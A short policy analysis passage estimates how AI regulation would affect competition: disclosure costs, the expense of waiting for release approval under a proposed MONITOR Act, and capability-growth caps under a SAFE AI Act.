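By a rough estimate, disclosure alone is a small obstacle. If frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company just above California's threshold, and less than 4 per cent of the cost of the $140 million training run. Compute contracts and research budgets are much larger barriers.

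Waiting for permission to release a model could cost a newcomer far more than the paperwork. A company with one model that spends $20 million a month would spend $60 million during a three-month wait for approval, with no sales to offset it. If the company succeeded, it would soon outgrow an exemption based on revenue, and if it wanted to train a frontier model, it wouldn't qualify for one based on compute. The MONITOR Act's effect on new entrants would therefore depend heavily on how quickly the regulator made decisions.

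The SAFE AI Act could also affect competition by letting CAISI limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or how much compute and other inputs companies use. If every developer faced the same maximum growth rate, a challenger with a model half as capable as the leader's could never catch up while the leader grew at that rate. If the limits applied only to the most capable models, followers could close the gap.
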